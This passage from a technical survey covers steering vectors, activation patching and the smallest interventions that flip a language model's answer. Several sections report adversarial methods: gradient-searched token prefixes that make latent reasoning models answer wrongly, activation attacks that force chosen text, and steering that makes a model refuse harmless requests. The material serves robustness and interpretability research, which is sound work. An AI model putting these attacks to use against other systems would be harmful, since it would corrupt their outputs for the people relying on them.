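The rise in accuracy from 14% to 72% measures the side effects of a fixed push, not the smallest push that shortens the reasoning. At layer 24, the 10% push did no measurable harm, but it shortened the reasoning by only 3%.

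Pushes of different sizes had similar effects at the two layers. The 10% push at layer 18 shortened the reasoning by 31% and left accuracy at 56%. The 25% push at layer 24 shortened it by 33% and left accuracy at 61%, but the accuracy difference is well within the noise for 64 problems. Layer 24 therefore seems to need a larger push for the same effect, and that push may be no safer for accuracy. The researchers also built a new vector at each layer, so some of the difference between layers may come from the vector's direction.

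### A few very large coordinates

Many networks have massive activations, which are a few coordinates with values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In language models, they usually appear in early layers, persist through the residual stream and shrink near the output. They can distort any unit of intervention size that is based on the activation's length.

Suppose one coordinate of the running example grows to 1,000. The activation's length rises from 100 to about 1,005, so a push of 4 falls from 4% of the length to 0.4%, even though the other 4,095 coordinates haven't changed. If the large coordinate disappears in the last few layers, the relative size of the same push rises again. The lower percentage partly reflects a real effect, because normalisation divides by the full length and so shrinks the push in the next layer's input. Measuring the push against the natural change avoids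 much of the distortion, because the large coordinate cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other if its value is nearly the same on both prompts.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that these coordinates also make networks more robust. In a common type of network, a neuron with weights **a** and bias *b* switches on or off where **a**·**x** + *b* = 0, and an input **x** is |**a**·**x** + *b*|/|**a**| from that boundary. One very large coordinate can dominate this sum and move the input far from the boundary. Their proof assumes that every neuron gives the coordinate enough weight and leaves out attention and normalisation.

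Researchers attacked token embeddings before and after setting the largest coordinates to zero. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing these coordinates reduced the share of predictions that survived the attack from 59.4% to 2.0%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates reduced it only to 57.3%. In Pythia-160M, the share fell from 6.6% to 1.0%, compared with 6.1% for random coordinates. Removing the large coordinates also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26% in the first model and from 41% to 21% in the second, so some of the lost robustness may reflect a damaged network.

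Distance from neuron boundaries also differs from distance to a flip. Janiak and colleagues found that a line between two dissimilar prompts typically crosses one stable-region boundary, while hundreds or thousands of neurons switch sign along it. When fewer neuron boundaries are nearby, the response is closer to linear, which should make *g*/|**w**| more accurate. But the gap can still fall steeply within that linear region, so the margin may be small.

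### One position, every position or every generated token

A push at an earlier token can affect the model's next-token prediction only if attention in a later layer carries its effect to the last position. After the last layer, there is no later attention layer, so the margin at every earlier position is infinite. At earlier layers, several positions may hold information that the answer depends on.

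*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) gives some evidence of this movement between positions. For Qwen1.5-4B on science questions, rewording a prompt changed the log-probability of the target answer by 2.49 on average. Removing the resulting difference in activations reduced this change to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 halfway through, and 0.73 three quarters of the way through. Later attention layers probably brought part of the difference back from positions the intervention did not cover, and fewer such layers remain after a late intervention. The intervention's effect also increased with depth in the other ten models tested.

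When a push covers several positions, how we add up its size can determine whether it looks smaller than a push at one position. The table extends the earlier example, which has ten positions, a gap of 2.0, and a gradient of length 0.5 at each position.

| Intervention | Length at each position | Root of summed squares | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ten positions, each with its best push | 0.4 | 1.26 | 4 |
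| Ten positions, one shared push, gradients all parallel | 0.4 | 1.26 | 4 |
| Ten positions, one shared push, gradients all at right angles | 1.26 | 4 | 12.6 |

When ten token positions each get a tailored push, each push is a tenth the length of a single push at one position, but their lengths add up to the same total. The best default measure is the square root of the summed squared lengths, because it is the ordinary Euclidean length of all the pushes joined into one long vector. Steering usually adds the same vector at every position. If the gradients at those positions are unrelated, the intervention is no smaller by this Euclidean measure than a single push.

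Pushing at every generated token also makes the total size of the intervention depend on the length of the reply. *Steering the Language Axis* pushed the last prompt token and then each generated token as the model processed it. A 40-token reply takes 40 passes, so the total is about 6.3 (√40) times the length of one push. In the halt-vector study, a 10% push repeated over 4,746 tokens would have a total size of about 6.9 activation lengths. At layer 6, the push cut the reasoning to 981 tokens, which lowers the total to 3.1, so a stronger effect can make the same intervention look smaller.

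Pushing a single position is the simplest way to measure a flip in the next token. For a longer reply, a study should report the length of each push, the number of positions pushed and the total up to the first token at which the answer changes, because later pushes didn't cause that change. It is also useful to stop pushing after the flip, to test whether the new text alone keeps the reply on its changed course, as it can.

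### Measuring a profile over layers

Measuring the margin at several layers, such as every fourth one, is more informative than measuring it at a single layer. The prompts, flip criterion, token position and search effort should stay the same across layers. A graph should show both the raw margin, which is the length of the push, and the relative margin, which is that length as a share of the activation's length. With a gain of 2 in the earlier table, the raw margin rises with depth while the relative margin falls, so either curve alone would mislead. If massive activations dominate the activation's length, the size of natural changes is a better second unit. The exact margin at the output matrix gives a fixed endpoint for the profile across layers.

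The best layer depends on the model. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that the best layer for steering refusal was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model. Even at Qwen's best layer, steering moved 71% of prompts in the wrong direction.

Because of this variation, experimenters are tempted to try every layer and report the best result, which exaggerates the effect. Suppose a push flips the answer on half of all prompts at each of 32 layers, and a study tests 64 prompts per layer. If the noise is independent between layers, the best layer will appear to flip about 63%. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge a risk of this kind in their work on recovery from steering. They tested two layers of Gemma-2-27B and kept the one with more recoveries. They also chose an earlier layer of Llama-3.3-70B because its results were easier to interpret, although they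 made this choice before their main ablation experiments.

*How Far Can You Steer?* uses a safer procedure. It scans all layers on one set of questions, refines the choice within a nine-layer window, and fixes the layer and strength before testing them on new questions. The effects on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945. However, the first scan uses the same coefficient at every layer, so it gives some layers a larger relative push than others.

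Researchers can also choose the layer from the training examples alone. *Sweep Less, Steer More* ranks layers by how well their activations separate examples with and without the behaviour. With activations averaged over the whole reply, the top-ranked layers were at or near the best layer for steering in most cases. With activations from only the last token, the method often failed. For three behaviours in a Qwen model, it selected layers 24 to 30, while steering worked best at layers 14 to 18.

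## Finding the smallest patch or change to the prompt

Experimenters measure a push by its length, but they usually measure a patch by the number of components it replaces and a prompt edit by the number of tokens it changes. Finding the smallest patch or edit therefore means choosing among sets of components or tokens, and gradients help less with that than with finding the smallest push.

### Three sizes for a patch

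Suppose a component has activation **h** in the run an experimenter wants to change and **h′** in the source run. The experimenter can shrink the patch by moving the activation only part of the way, to **h** + *t*(**h′** − **h**). The patch's size is the smallest fraction *t* that flips the answer. The same fraction moves the activation farther when the two prompts are unrelated than when they are similar, so the distance |**h′** − **h**| is worth reporting too.

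Another way to make a patch smaller is to replace fewer attention heads, neurons or token positions. The number needed depends on how widely the model distributes the computation across them. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), 9 heads accounted for 90% of a copying behaviour in a model trained to use few attention connections, compared with 61 heads in the ordinary version. The number also depends on where the patch is applied. Replacing the last token's activation after the last layer exactly reproduces the source run's next-token prediction, so one replacement is always enough there if the source prompt gives a different answer. A count is therefore informative only if the layer and type of component are stated.

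The third size is the rank of the replaced subspace. If the columns of **P** are *r* perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched activation is

**h + PPᵀ(h′ − h),**

which takes the source run's values along those *r* directions and leaves the rest alone. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that replacing individual neurons is a special case, with directions along the neurons' own axes. The smallest rank that flips an answer therefore can't exceed the smallest number of neurons in the same component.

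Rank is a useful measure of a patch's size only when one subspace has to work for many pairs of prompts. For a single pair, a rank-one patch along **h′** − **h** is the same as replacing the whole activation, so if that replacement flips the answer, the smallest rank is always one.

### Ranking, adding and pruning

A typical search for the fewest components has three steps:

1. Estimate how much replacing each component would lower the answer gap.
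2. Replace the components in that order, largest estimated fall first, until the answer flips.
3. Put each component's original activation back in turn, and keep it if the answer stays flipped.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch by treating it as a push and applying the linear formula, so the estimated change in the gap is **w**·(**h′** − **h**). One backward pass gives **w** for every component, whereas measuring the effects exactly takes a separate run for each component.

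Attribution patching's estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the average error for the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and task. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. Adding a term for the curvature of the response raised its estimated rank to 12th.

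*AtP\** (2024) identifies two ways attribution patching can miss an important component. The attention softmax may be saturated, so its gradient is almost zero even though a full patch would change it a lot. Or a component may have large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel in the estimate. The estimates are best used to choose which components to measure exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) also used a small sample of exact patches to correct the remaining estimates, which lowered the error by up to 26% for the same amount of computation.

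*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies answers that a model changed because of a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. The researchers replaced one attention head at a time with its value from a run without the cue, ranked the heads by how many answers this restored, and then replaced the top 8 or 16 together on new prompts. Fixing the number of heads and reporting the share of answers that flip avoids a separate search for every prompt. In one test, replacing three early heads restored 17 of 76 answers.

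### A minimum that greedy search misses

In an invented example, the answer gap is 2.0 and there are five components, A to E. Replacing C lowers the gap by 0.9, D by 0.8 and E by 0.6, and these effects are additive. Replacing A or B alone does nothing, but replacing both lowers the gap by 2.5, because a later component responds only when both of its inputs change.

| Components replaced | Answer gap |
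|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 2.0 |
| C | 1.1 |
| C and D | 0.3 |
| C, D and E | −0.3 |
| A and B | −0.5 |

The search adds C, then D, then E, and the answer flips when it adds E. Pruning removes nothing, because any two of the three leave the gap at 0.3 or more. The search therefore reports a minimum of three, although the true minimum is two.

Better estimates wouldn't help, because the true effect of replacing A or B alone is zero. Zhang and Wang's curvature correction covers one component at a time, and they note that patching components together adds a further term for every pair. Testing all pairs takes only ten runs here, but a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million triples.

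In this case, the search finds the answer if it starts with all five components replaced and restores them one at a time. The gap starts at −2.8 and rises to −2.2 when E is restored, to −1.4 when D is restored as well, and to −0.5 when C is too. Only A and B are still replaced, and restoring either one undoes the flip. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain why the two search directions give different results. A and B form an AND gate, whose members look useless when patched one at a time into an otherwise unchanged run. In an OR gate, where either member is enough, each looks useless when restored one at a time in a fully patched run. A search that starts from the fully patched run and ranks components only once may therefore discard both members of an OR gate, so it has to measure the effects again after restoring each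 component.

Neither direction guarantees the smallest patch. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an exact description of the smallest set of components that meets a criterion, provided that adding components to a set that meets it never makes it fail. The proof concerns circuits that preserve a behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to patches that cause a flip. A set of components is blocking if leaving all of them unpatched prevents the flip, even when everything else is patched. The smallest flipping patch is then the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. In the example, each pair with one component from A and B and one from C, D and E is a blocking set. All six pairs contain A or B, and no single component is in all six, so the smallest flipping patch is A and B together.

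This approach can prove a minimum for small problems, but it assumes that replacing one more component never pushes the answer back, which may not hold in real models. For most models, a search gives an upper bound on the minimum. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise warn that researchers who publish a circuit typically don't claim it is the smallest.

### Backup components and source prompts

Some components become active only when others are disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose a head contributes 3.0 to an answer gap of 2.0. Replacing it with a neutral value should lower the gap to −1.0 and flip the answer, but if a backup restores 2.1, the gap falls only to 1.1. Flipping the answer then requires replacing the backup too, and a search that tests heads only in the undisturbed model may miss that backup.

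The smallest patch also depends on the source prompt. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", an experimenter might take activations from "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark, or from the same sentence in Italian, which changes the language. These two sources may require patching different components.

A patch that works on one text may fail on most others, even when the replacement activations come from similar sources. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes a probe that gave a human-written news article a 0.7% probability of being AI-generated. Replacing 62 of 9,216 neuron activations (0.67%) with values from an AI-written article raised this to 65.4%. In the same round of the experiment, patching the same 62 neurons flipped only 47 of 750 texts (6.3%).

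Controls can show whether the source prompt's content matters. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeats each patch with a source prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens, and also with the same number of randomly chosen heads. The paper concludes that the circuit carries the source's content only if the original patch outperforms both controls.

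### When one position restores only part of an effect

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) patched single token positions to find where a model stores its confidence in an answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own earlier answer and had it choose a phrase describing its confidence. In high-confidence trials, they replaced the embeddings of all the answer tokens with averages from other trials. Stated confidence fell to the lowest class, and the first token of the confidence report changed in every trial.

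They then restored the original activation at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring it at the newline directly after the answer brought back part of the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring it at the colon just before the report brought back nearly all of the confidence, but only at later layers, with a sharp rise after layer 30. Restoring it at the token after the newline had no effect.

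The colon's success is the least informative of these results, because late in the network its activation almost determines the next token. The newline is more interesting because it comes before the model has to give a rating. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the newline had only a partial effect because the damaged answer tokens continued to affect every other position and layer, and because the model may use several overlapping mechanisms.

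Other tests also suggest that the information takes several routes. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline had no effect with the original prompt, which has over a hundred tokens between the two, but changed up to about 21% of the reports with a much shorter prompt. The information probably also travels through the tokens in between, so a complete restoration might require patches at several positions. A partial effect shows that a position contributes, but it doesn't give the size of the smallest patch that flips the report.

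### Patches through inactive pathways

Replacing a subspace of a component can change an answer in a way that replacing the whole component doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number *x*. It has three hidden units with values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output. The second could, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant.

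Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that weights the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But fully replacing the value of the first unit, the second, or both has no effect on the output. Patching along the direction works because it uses the difference in the first unit to switch on the second, which stays at zero for every ordinary input.

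Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the prompt, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands over some milk, and the model has to name the recipient. The patch is meant to change the model's answer from "Mary", which is correct, to "John". Patching along a trained direction in one MLP layer lowered the answer gap by 46.7% on average, while replacing the layer's entire hidden activation raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They call this an interpretability illusion because the patch seems to locate information in a layer that normally contributes little.

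Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine fails the same test. In the small network, the third unit carries the signal, but part of its direction lies where the output matrix has no effect. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect. Wu and colleagues see such cases as facts about the geometry of representations. They also regard the GPT-2 evidence as weak because the MLP patches flipped at most 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the gap because several components usually share a task, and three components that each moved the gap by half would together flip the answer.

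The objection about the test is convincing, but it doesn't explain why part of an activation should have a larger effect than the whole. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole patch. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. On this approximation, the rest of GPT-2's MLP activation would contribute about −55%.

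They attribute much of the excess to training that rewards the largest possible effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one trained direction just before the output moved the gap three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across fourteen models, training the directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input brought their effects close to that target.

If patching a subspace flips the answer through a dormant pathway, the flip still counts for a causal margin, because the patched model does give the other answer. But it doesn't establish that the model normally uses that subspace to choose between the answers. Reporting the effect of the whole patch at the same site lets readers see whether the subspace's effect is unusually large.

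### Changing the prompt

An experimenter can change a prompt by adding a vector to its token embeddings. This is the earliest point at which to intervene in the model, and the usual gradient searches apply. But the resulting embedding usually matches no token, so nobody could type the changed prompt. Real edits replace, insert or delete tokens, and even the nearest token's embedding may be much farther from the original than the length of the smallest added vector that causes a flip.

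Replacing tokens changes their embeddings. The smallest embedding change that flips the answer therefore can't be larger than the smallest change produced by a token replacement that flips it at the same positions. But not every embedding change corresponds to a token replacement, so even if a small embedding change flips the answer, a small rewording may not.

Gradient-guided substitution uses embeddings to search for edits made of real tokens. If **w** is the gradient of the gap with respect to a token's embedding **e**, replacing that token with one whose embedding is **e′** changes the gap by about **w**·(**e′** − **e**). The search ranks possible replacements by this estimate, runs the model on a sample of the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. Running the model is necessary because token embeddings are often too far apart for the linear estimate to be accurate.

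Edit count alone is a poor measure of how much a prompt has changed. Changing "France" to "Spain" in a question about a capital city is a single edit, and the model should change its answer. The search therefore has to exclude edits that alter the correct answer. Requiring the same meaning isn't enough, because a paraphrase can change nearly every token. A few stray tokens before a question may leave its meaning intact but produce text that no ordinary user would write. A study of everyday reliability therefore needs to limit the number of edits, preserve the meaning and keep the text fluent. A study of deliberate attacks may drop the fluency requirement, which can allow a smaller edit to flip the answer.

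### Latent reasoning models

Latent reasoning models replace most or all of their written reasoning with a short series of vectors. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a few tokens before a maths problem could make these models answer wrongly. They found the tokens with a gradient-guided search and left the problem and its correct answer unchanged. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with each latent model listed below the written-reasoning model it was built from.

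| Model | Reasoning | No prefix | 3 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Written | 40.7% | 30.2% | 25.3% |
| CODI | Latent | 56.0% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Written | 77.3% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| CoLaR | Latent | 27.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Assuming no wrong answer became right, three tokens were enough to flip about 86% of CODI's correct answers but only 26% of Llama's. These are lower bounds because the search may have missed a prefix that works.

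The search may also work better on latent models, since gradients can pass through continuous vectors but not through a choice of written tokens. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the latent models again lost more accuracy when Chen and colleagues added irrelevant statements containing numbers, without using gradients.

Numerical tokens were especially disruptive to CODI, appearing in 70% of the five-token prefixes found for it but in fewer than 1% of those found for Llama. When the search was limited to non-numerical tokens, it lowered CODI's accuracy to 26%, compared with 7.8% when numbers were allowed. The measured robustness therefore depended heavily on which tokens the search could use.

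Chen and colleagues then kept the original question but replaced the model's latent reasoning vectors with those from the run with the misleading prefix. CoLaR's accuracy fell from 27.3% to 1.0% and CODI's from 56.0% to 33.0%, but the accuracy of a third model, RoT, hardly changed. In models that also process images, replacing the latent vectors usually made little difference, even though tiny changes to the image caused many wrong answers. Those flips seem to bypass the latent reasoning almost entirely.

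### Why the margins have no common scale

An early study tried to compare changes to activations and tokens by counting bits. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed the activations of the first *a* tokens, just after the embedding layer, to make models produce a chosen random text. The longest text that worked half the time grew in proportion to *a*:

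***t* = κ*a*.**

The constant κ was about 24 output tokens per controlled activation in Pythia-70M and 128 in Pythia-1.4B. It fell to 105 in Pythia-2.8B, although that model's activations are wider.

Fort counted 16 bits for each activation coordinate and about 15.6 bits for each output token. In Pythia-70M, which has 512 coordinates, controlling one output bit took 512 × 16 / (24.2 × 15.6) ≈ 21.7 input bits. The figure was between 15 and 25 for the Pythia models and 49 for Phi-1. When Fort replaced tokens in Pythia-70M instead, controlling one output token took about 8 input tokens, or 8.3 input bits per output bit. He considered the two results close, given how different the methods are.

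These figures measure how much output an intervention can control, not how small an intervention can be and still cause a flip. Fort did not limit the length of the push, and each coordinate counts as 16 bits however far it moves.

Converting everything to Euclidean length doesn't give a fair ranking either. Any patch is also a push, so the shortest flipping push at a site is never longer than the shortest flipping patch there. Prompt edits would rank poorly because even a one-character typo moves an activation much farther than the worst-case push in the running example.

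Counts don't convert into one another either, because no fixed number of attention heads is equivalent to one edited word. Suppose one model flips after a push of 4% or an edit of three tokens, and another flips after a push of 8% or an edit of one token. The first is more sensitive to pushes and the second to edits, so neither is more robust overall. A study that uses several kinds of intervention should compare models on each kind separately.

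## Checking whether the flip changed the state the model uses

An intervention can change a model's answer without changing the information the model uses to compute it. Suppose a model is adding up a bill and has reached a running total of 12. If an edit changes that total to 15, the next total will be 19 if the next item costs 4 and 17 if it costs 2. An edit that only raises the logit of "19" also gives 19 when the item costs 4, but it gives the wrong answer when the item costs 2. Both edits flip the answer, and the causal margin alone doesn't distinguish them.

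### An edit that later computation uses

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve of Stanford built a task that separates the two cases. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves between eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state has a visible part that depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit that also depends on their order. They used two sets of rules for updating the hidden bit, based on the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈.

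The researchers edited the activation at layer 12, at the token where the hidden bit had just been written. They took the average activation for the state with the opposite bit, subtracted the average for the current state, and added the part of this difference that lay along 16 chosen directions. They left the written token unchanged. They then checked the model's prediction of the next hidden bit, using only cases where the edited and original states lead to different next bits.

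The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of Q₈ cases and 91% of D₈ cases. It did so in only about 2% of cases when edits of the same rank were made in random directions or in directions perpendicular to the chosen ones. In Mistral-7B, the rates for edits in the chosen directions were 93% and 94%.

A push towards one fixed answer might explain part of this result, so the researchers ran two more tests. In the move-swap test, they kept the edited state and changed the next move. The model gave the result of the actual move more often than that of the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈. In the conflicting-continuation test, they inserted an activation from a real occurrence of the edited state that had originally led to a different next bit. The model followed the current move in 80% of Q₈ cases and 90% of D₈ cases, and the old continuation in the rest.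 The edit therefore supplied a state that the model then updated.

A probe could not have shown that the flip changed the state the model uses. A probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the same token in both the original model and a version fine-tuned only on final answers, but after the edit both models predicted the next bit no better than chance. Neither had learned to write the running state, so the probe was reading a value that neither model used in its computation.

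One direction out of 3,584 was also enough to capture the edited state in Q₈, and two were enough in D₈. But the number of directions did not predict how many components used them. Blocking a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect in Q₈, while blocking four removed only 69% in D₈.

### Steering vectors that change the answer another way

Shih and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on function vectors, which are a type of steering vector. To build one, researchers find the attention heads that most help a model perform a task, average each head's output over many prompts, and add the averages.

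On the Q₈ task, adding a function vector produced the edited next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the direct edit's 80%. But the function vector was 2.2 times as long as the direct edit, the cosine between them was about 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that held the state. These measurements can't rule out that later layers converted the function vector into the same state.

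The next tests used two ordinary word tasks, changing present-tense verbs to the past in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt gave ten examples before the question. For translation, a correct prompt paired "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", while a shuffled prompt mixed up the pairs. The natural change was the distance between the last token's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts.

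The reference intervention patched the last token's activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and every later one. The model then preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts, and the gap between that answer and a fixed alternative rose by 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. The table gives the effects of other interventions as percentages of those increases.

| Intervention on the shuffled run | Qwen | Llama |
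|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation at one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector, full length | 54% | 82% |
| Prompt's own natural change, lengthened to match | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural change, lengthened to match | 61% | 9% |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same length | 18% | −32% |

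The full-length steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They shifted the answer strongly, but restoring the activation that the model produces on a correct prompt had almost no effect. So the vectors did not shift the answer at these sites by recreating that activation.

A small effect per unit of length would explain the vectors' failure at natural size more simply than a plateau would. If the response were proportional to length, Qwen's 54% would shrink to 54/77 ≈ 0.7% at natural size, which matches the measured value. The same calculation gives 3.2% for Llama, within the uncertainty of the measured 1.7%.

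In Llama, the vector for the right task had a clear effect and the controls of equal length did not, so the vector's direction mattered. In Qwen, three controls with other directions worked at least as well as the function vector, so its success is weak evidence that its direction relates specifically to past tense.

Two further experiments tested what happened to the added vector inside the network. In one, the researchers added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases they carried forward, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, at layer 18 or later in Llama and layer 22 or later in Qwen. The layers in between had apparently not turned the vector into a separate state that could persist without it.

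In the other experiment, they assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. The steering effect did not swap with the labels, and part of it stayed with the same label. This rules out a general signal for "the correct answer" as the explanation.

These results cover one task and one layer per model, and the researchers chose both because steering worked well there. They also tested Qwen and Llama on different tasks, so the difference in results may come from the tasks rather than the models. The one-layer patch replaced only the last token's activation, but the model could have represented the task at other positions or assembled it in later layers.

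### Margins many times the natural change

Suppose the answer gap is 2.0 and shrinks linearly with the length of the push, and patching in the full natural change lowers it by 0.1. A push in the same direction must then be 2.0/0.1 = 20 times as long as the natural change to close the gap. This multiple is the reciprocal of the share of the gap that the natural change closes, so it is very large when the site normally contributes little to the answer.

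A margin of 20 natural changes may therefore measure how large an edit must be to override a computation based on other positions or layers. Calling it the distance to the state in which the model represents the other answer as correct would be misleading. Patching a later site, or more positions, might require a far smaller multiple.

The function-vector experiments look like such a case. The researchers added the vectors at an earlier layer than any of the heads that supplied them, so the natural activation there may not yet have contained much information about the task. The shuffled and correct prompts also contained the same words, which probably kept the natural change small. The researchers chose the vectors' strength for a strong effect and did not look for the shortest push that flipped each answer, so 77 and 26 are not margins.

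### Short pushes along directions ordinary prompts never use

The shortest worst-case push raises the opposite worry. It may be well within the length of a natural change and still work through a dormant pathway, as some subspace patches do. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues construct a small network that shows how. It reads four numbers (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) and has three units:

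- 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5
- *b* − 0.5
- *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*

Each unit outputs its value if positive and zero otherwise. The network answers "A" if the total is above zero and "B" if not. Real A inputs give (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and real B inputs give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is 1 for all four.

The steering vector from B to A, the difference between the two averages, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The answer flips to A, but only because the third unit now outputs 0.5. If we move the steered activation to the nearest mixture of real A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the third unit switches off and the answer returns to B.

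A search for the shortest push can find the same route. From the first B activation, the push (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) reaches the boundary through the silent unit. Its length is 0.5, half the distance to either real A activation. The push (0, 0.5, 0, 0) has the same length but reaches the boundary through the second unit, which real A inputs activate, so length alone can't distinguish an ordinary route from an artificial one.

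Some evidence suggests that searches tend to find unusual directions in real text models. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) used a generative model to approximate the region that ordinary sentence embeddings occupy. Word substitutions chosen to fool a classifier moved embeddings away from that region, while random synonym substitutions for the same share of words did not. Changing the internal state directly is less restricted than choosing real words, so it could plausibly move the state further from the ordinary region.

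Even a push that starts and ends at ordinary activations may pass through unusual ones. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop. When the researchers moved an activation around the loop, the model's answer passed through the days in order. When they moved it in a straight line between two days, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent.

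If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would have length 1.95, while the path around the circle would have length 2.69. Restricting changes to the loop therefore gives a longer margin, but the path passes only through states that resemble those of ordinary prompts.

#### How to tell whether an activation is ordinary

Requiring the pushed activation to exactly equal a real one is too strict. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that, with probability one, pushing along a random vector or the usual difference-of-averages vector gives an activation that no prompt produces. Even a push chosen to create a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next. But these theorems would apply equally to a push of a billionth of a unit, so they don't distinguish minor departures from serious ones.

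Checking only a pushed activation's Mahalanobis distance, which depends on the mean and covariance of real activations, is too lenient, because the activation could have an unremarkable distance and still be recognisably artificial. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Real activations usually grew moderately in length through later layers, while artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer for each model, this change in length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. Measuring it for a pushed activation takes little extra computation, although the cutoff would need calibrating for each site.

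The same study suggests that some steering does move activations into regions they normally occupy. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations for refusals and compliant replies lay in separate basins, regions where later layers draw activations closer together. Pushing the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. This is compatible with the function-vector results, because an activation can enter the refusal basin without matching the activation the model would produce on a particular prompt. The two studies also steered different behaviours.

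### Why different vectors can have the same effect

A push that passes all these tests still may not identify "the" direction for a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, base their argument on the Jacobian **J**, here the matrix that turns a small push at the site into a change in the logits. If **Jn** = 0 for some vector **n**, then

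**J(v + n) = Jv**,

so adding **n** to a steering vector **v** leaves its effect unchanged, at least for pushes small enough for the linear approximation. There are infinitely many such vectors whenever **J** ignores even one direction.

If we consider only the answer gap, any vector perpendicular to the gradient **w** can serve as **n**. In the running example, the worst-case push has length 4. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 20, or its opposite, gives a push of length 20.4 that also closes the gap. These two longer pushes flip the same answer even though they point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92 between them.

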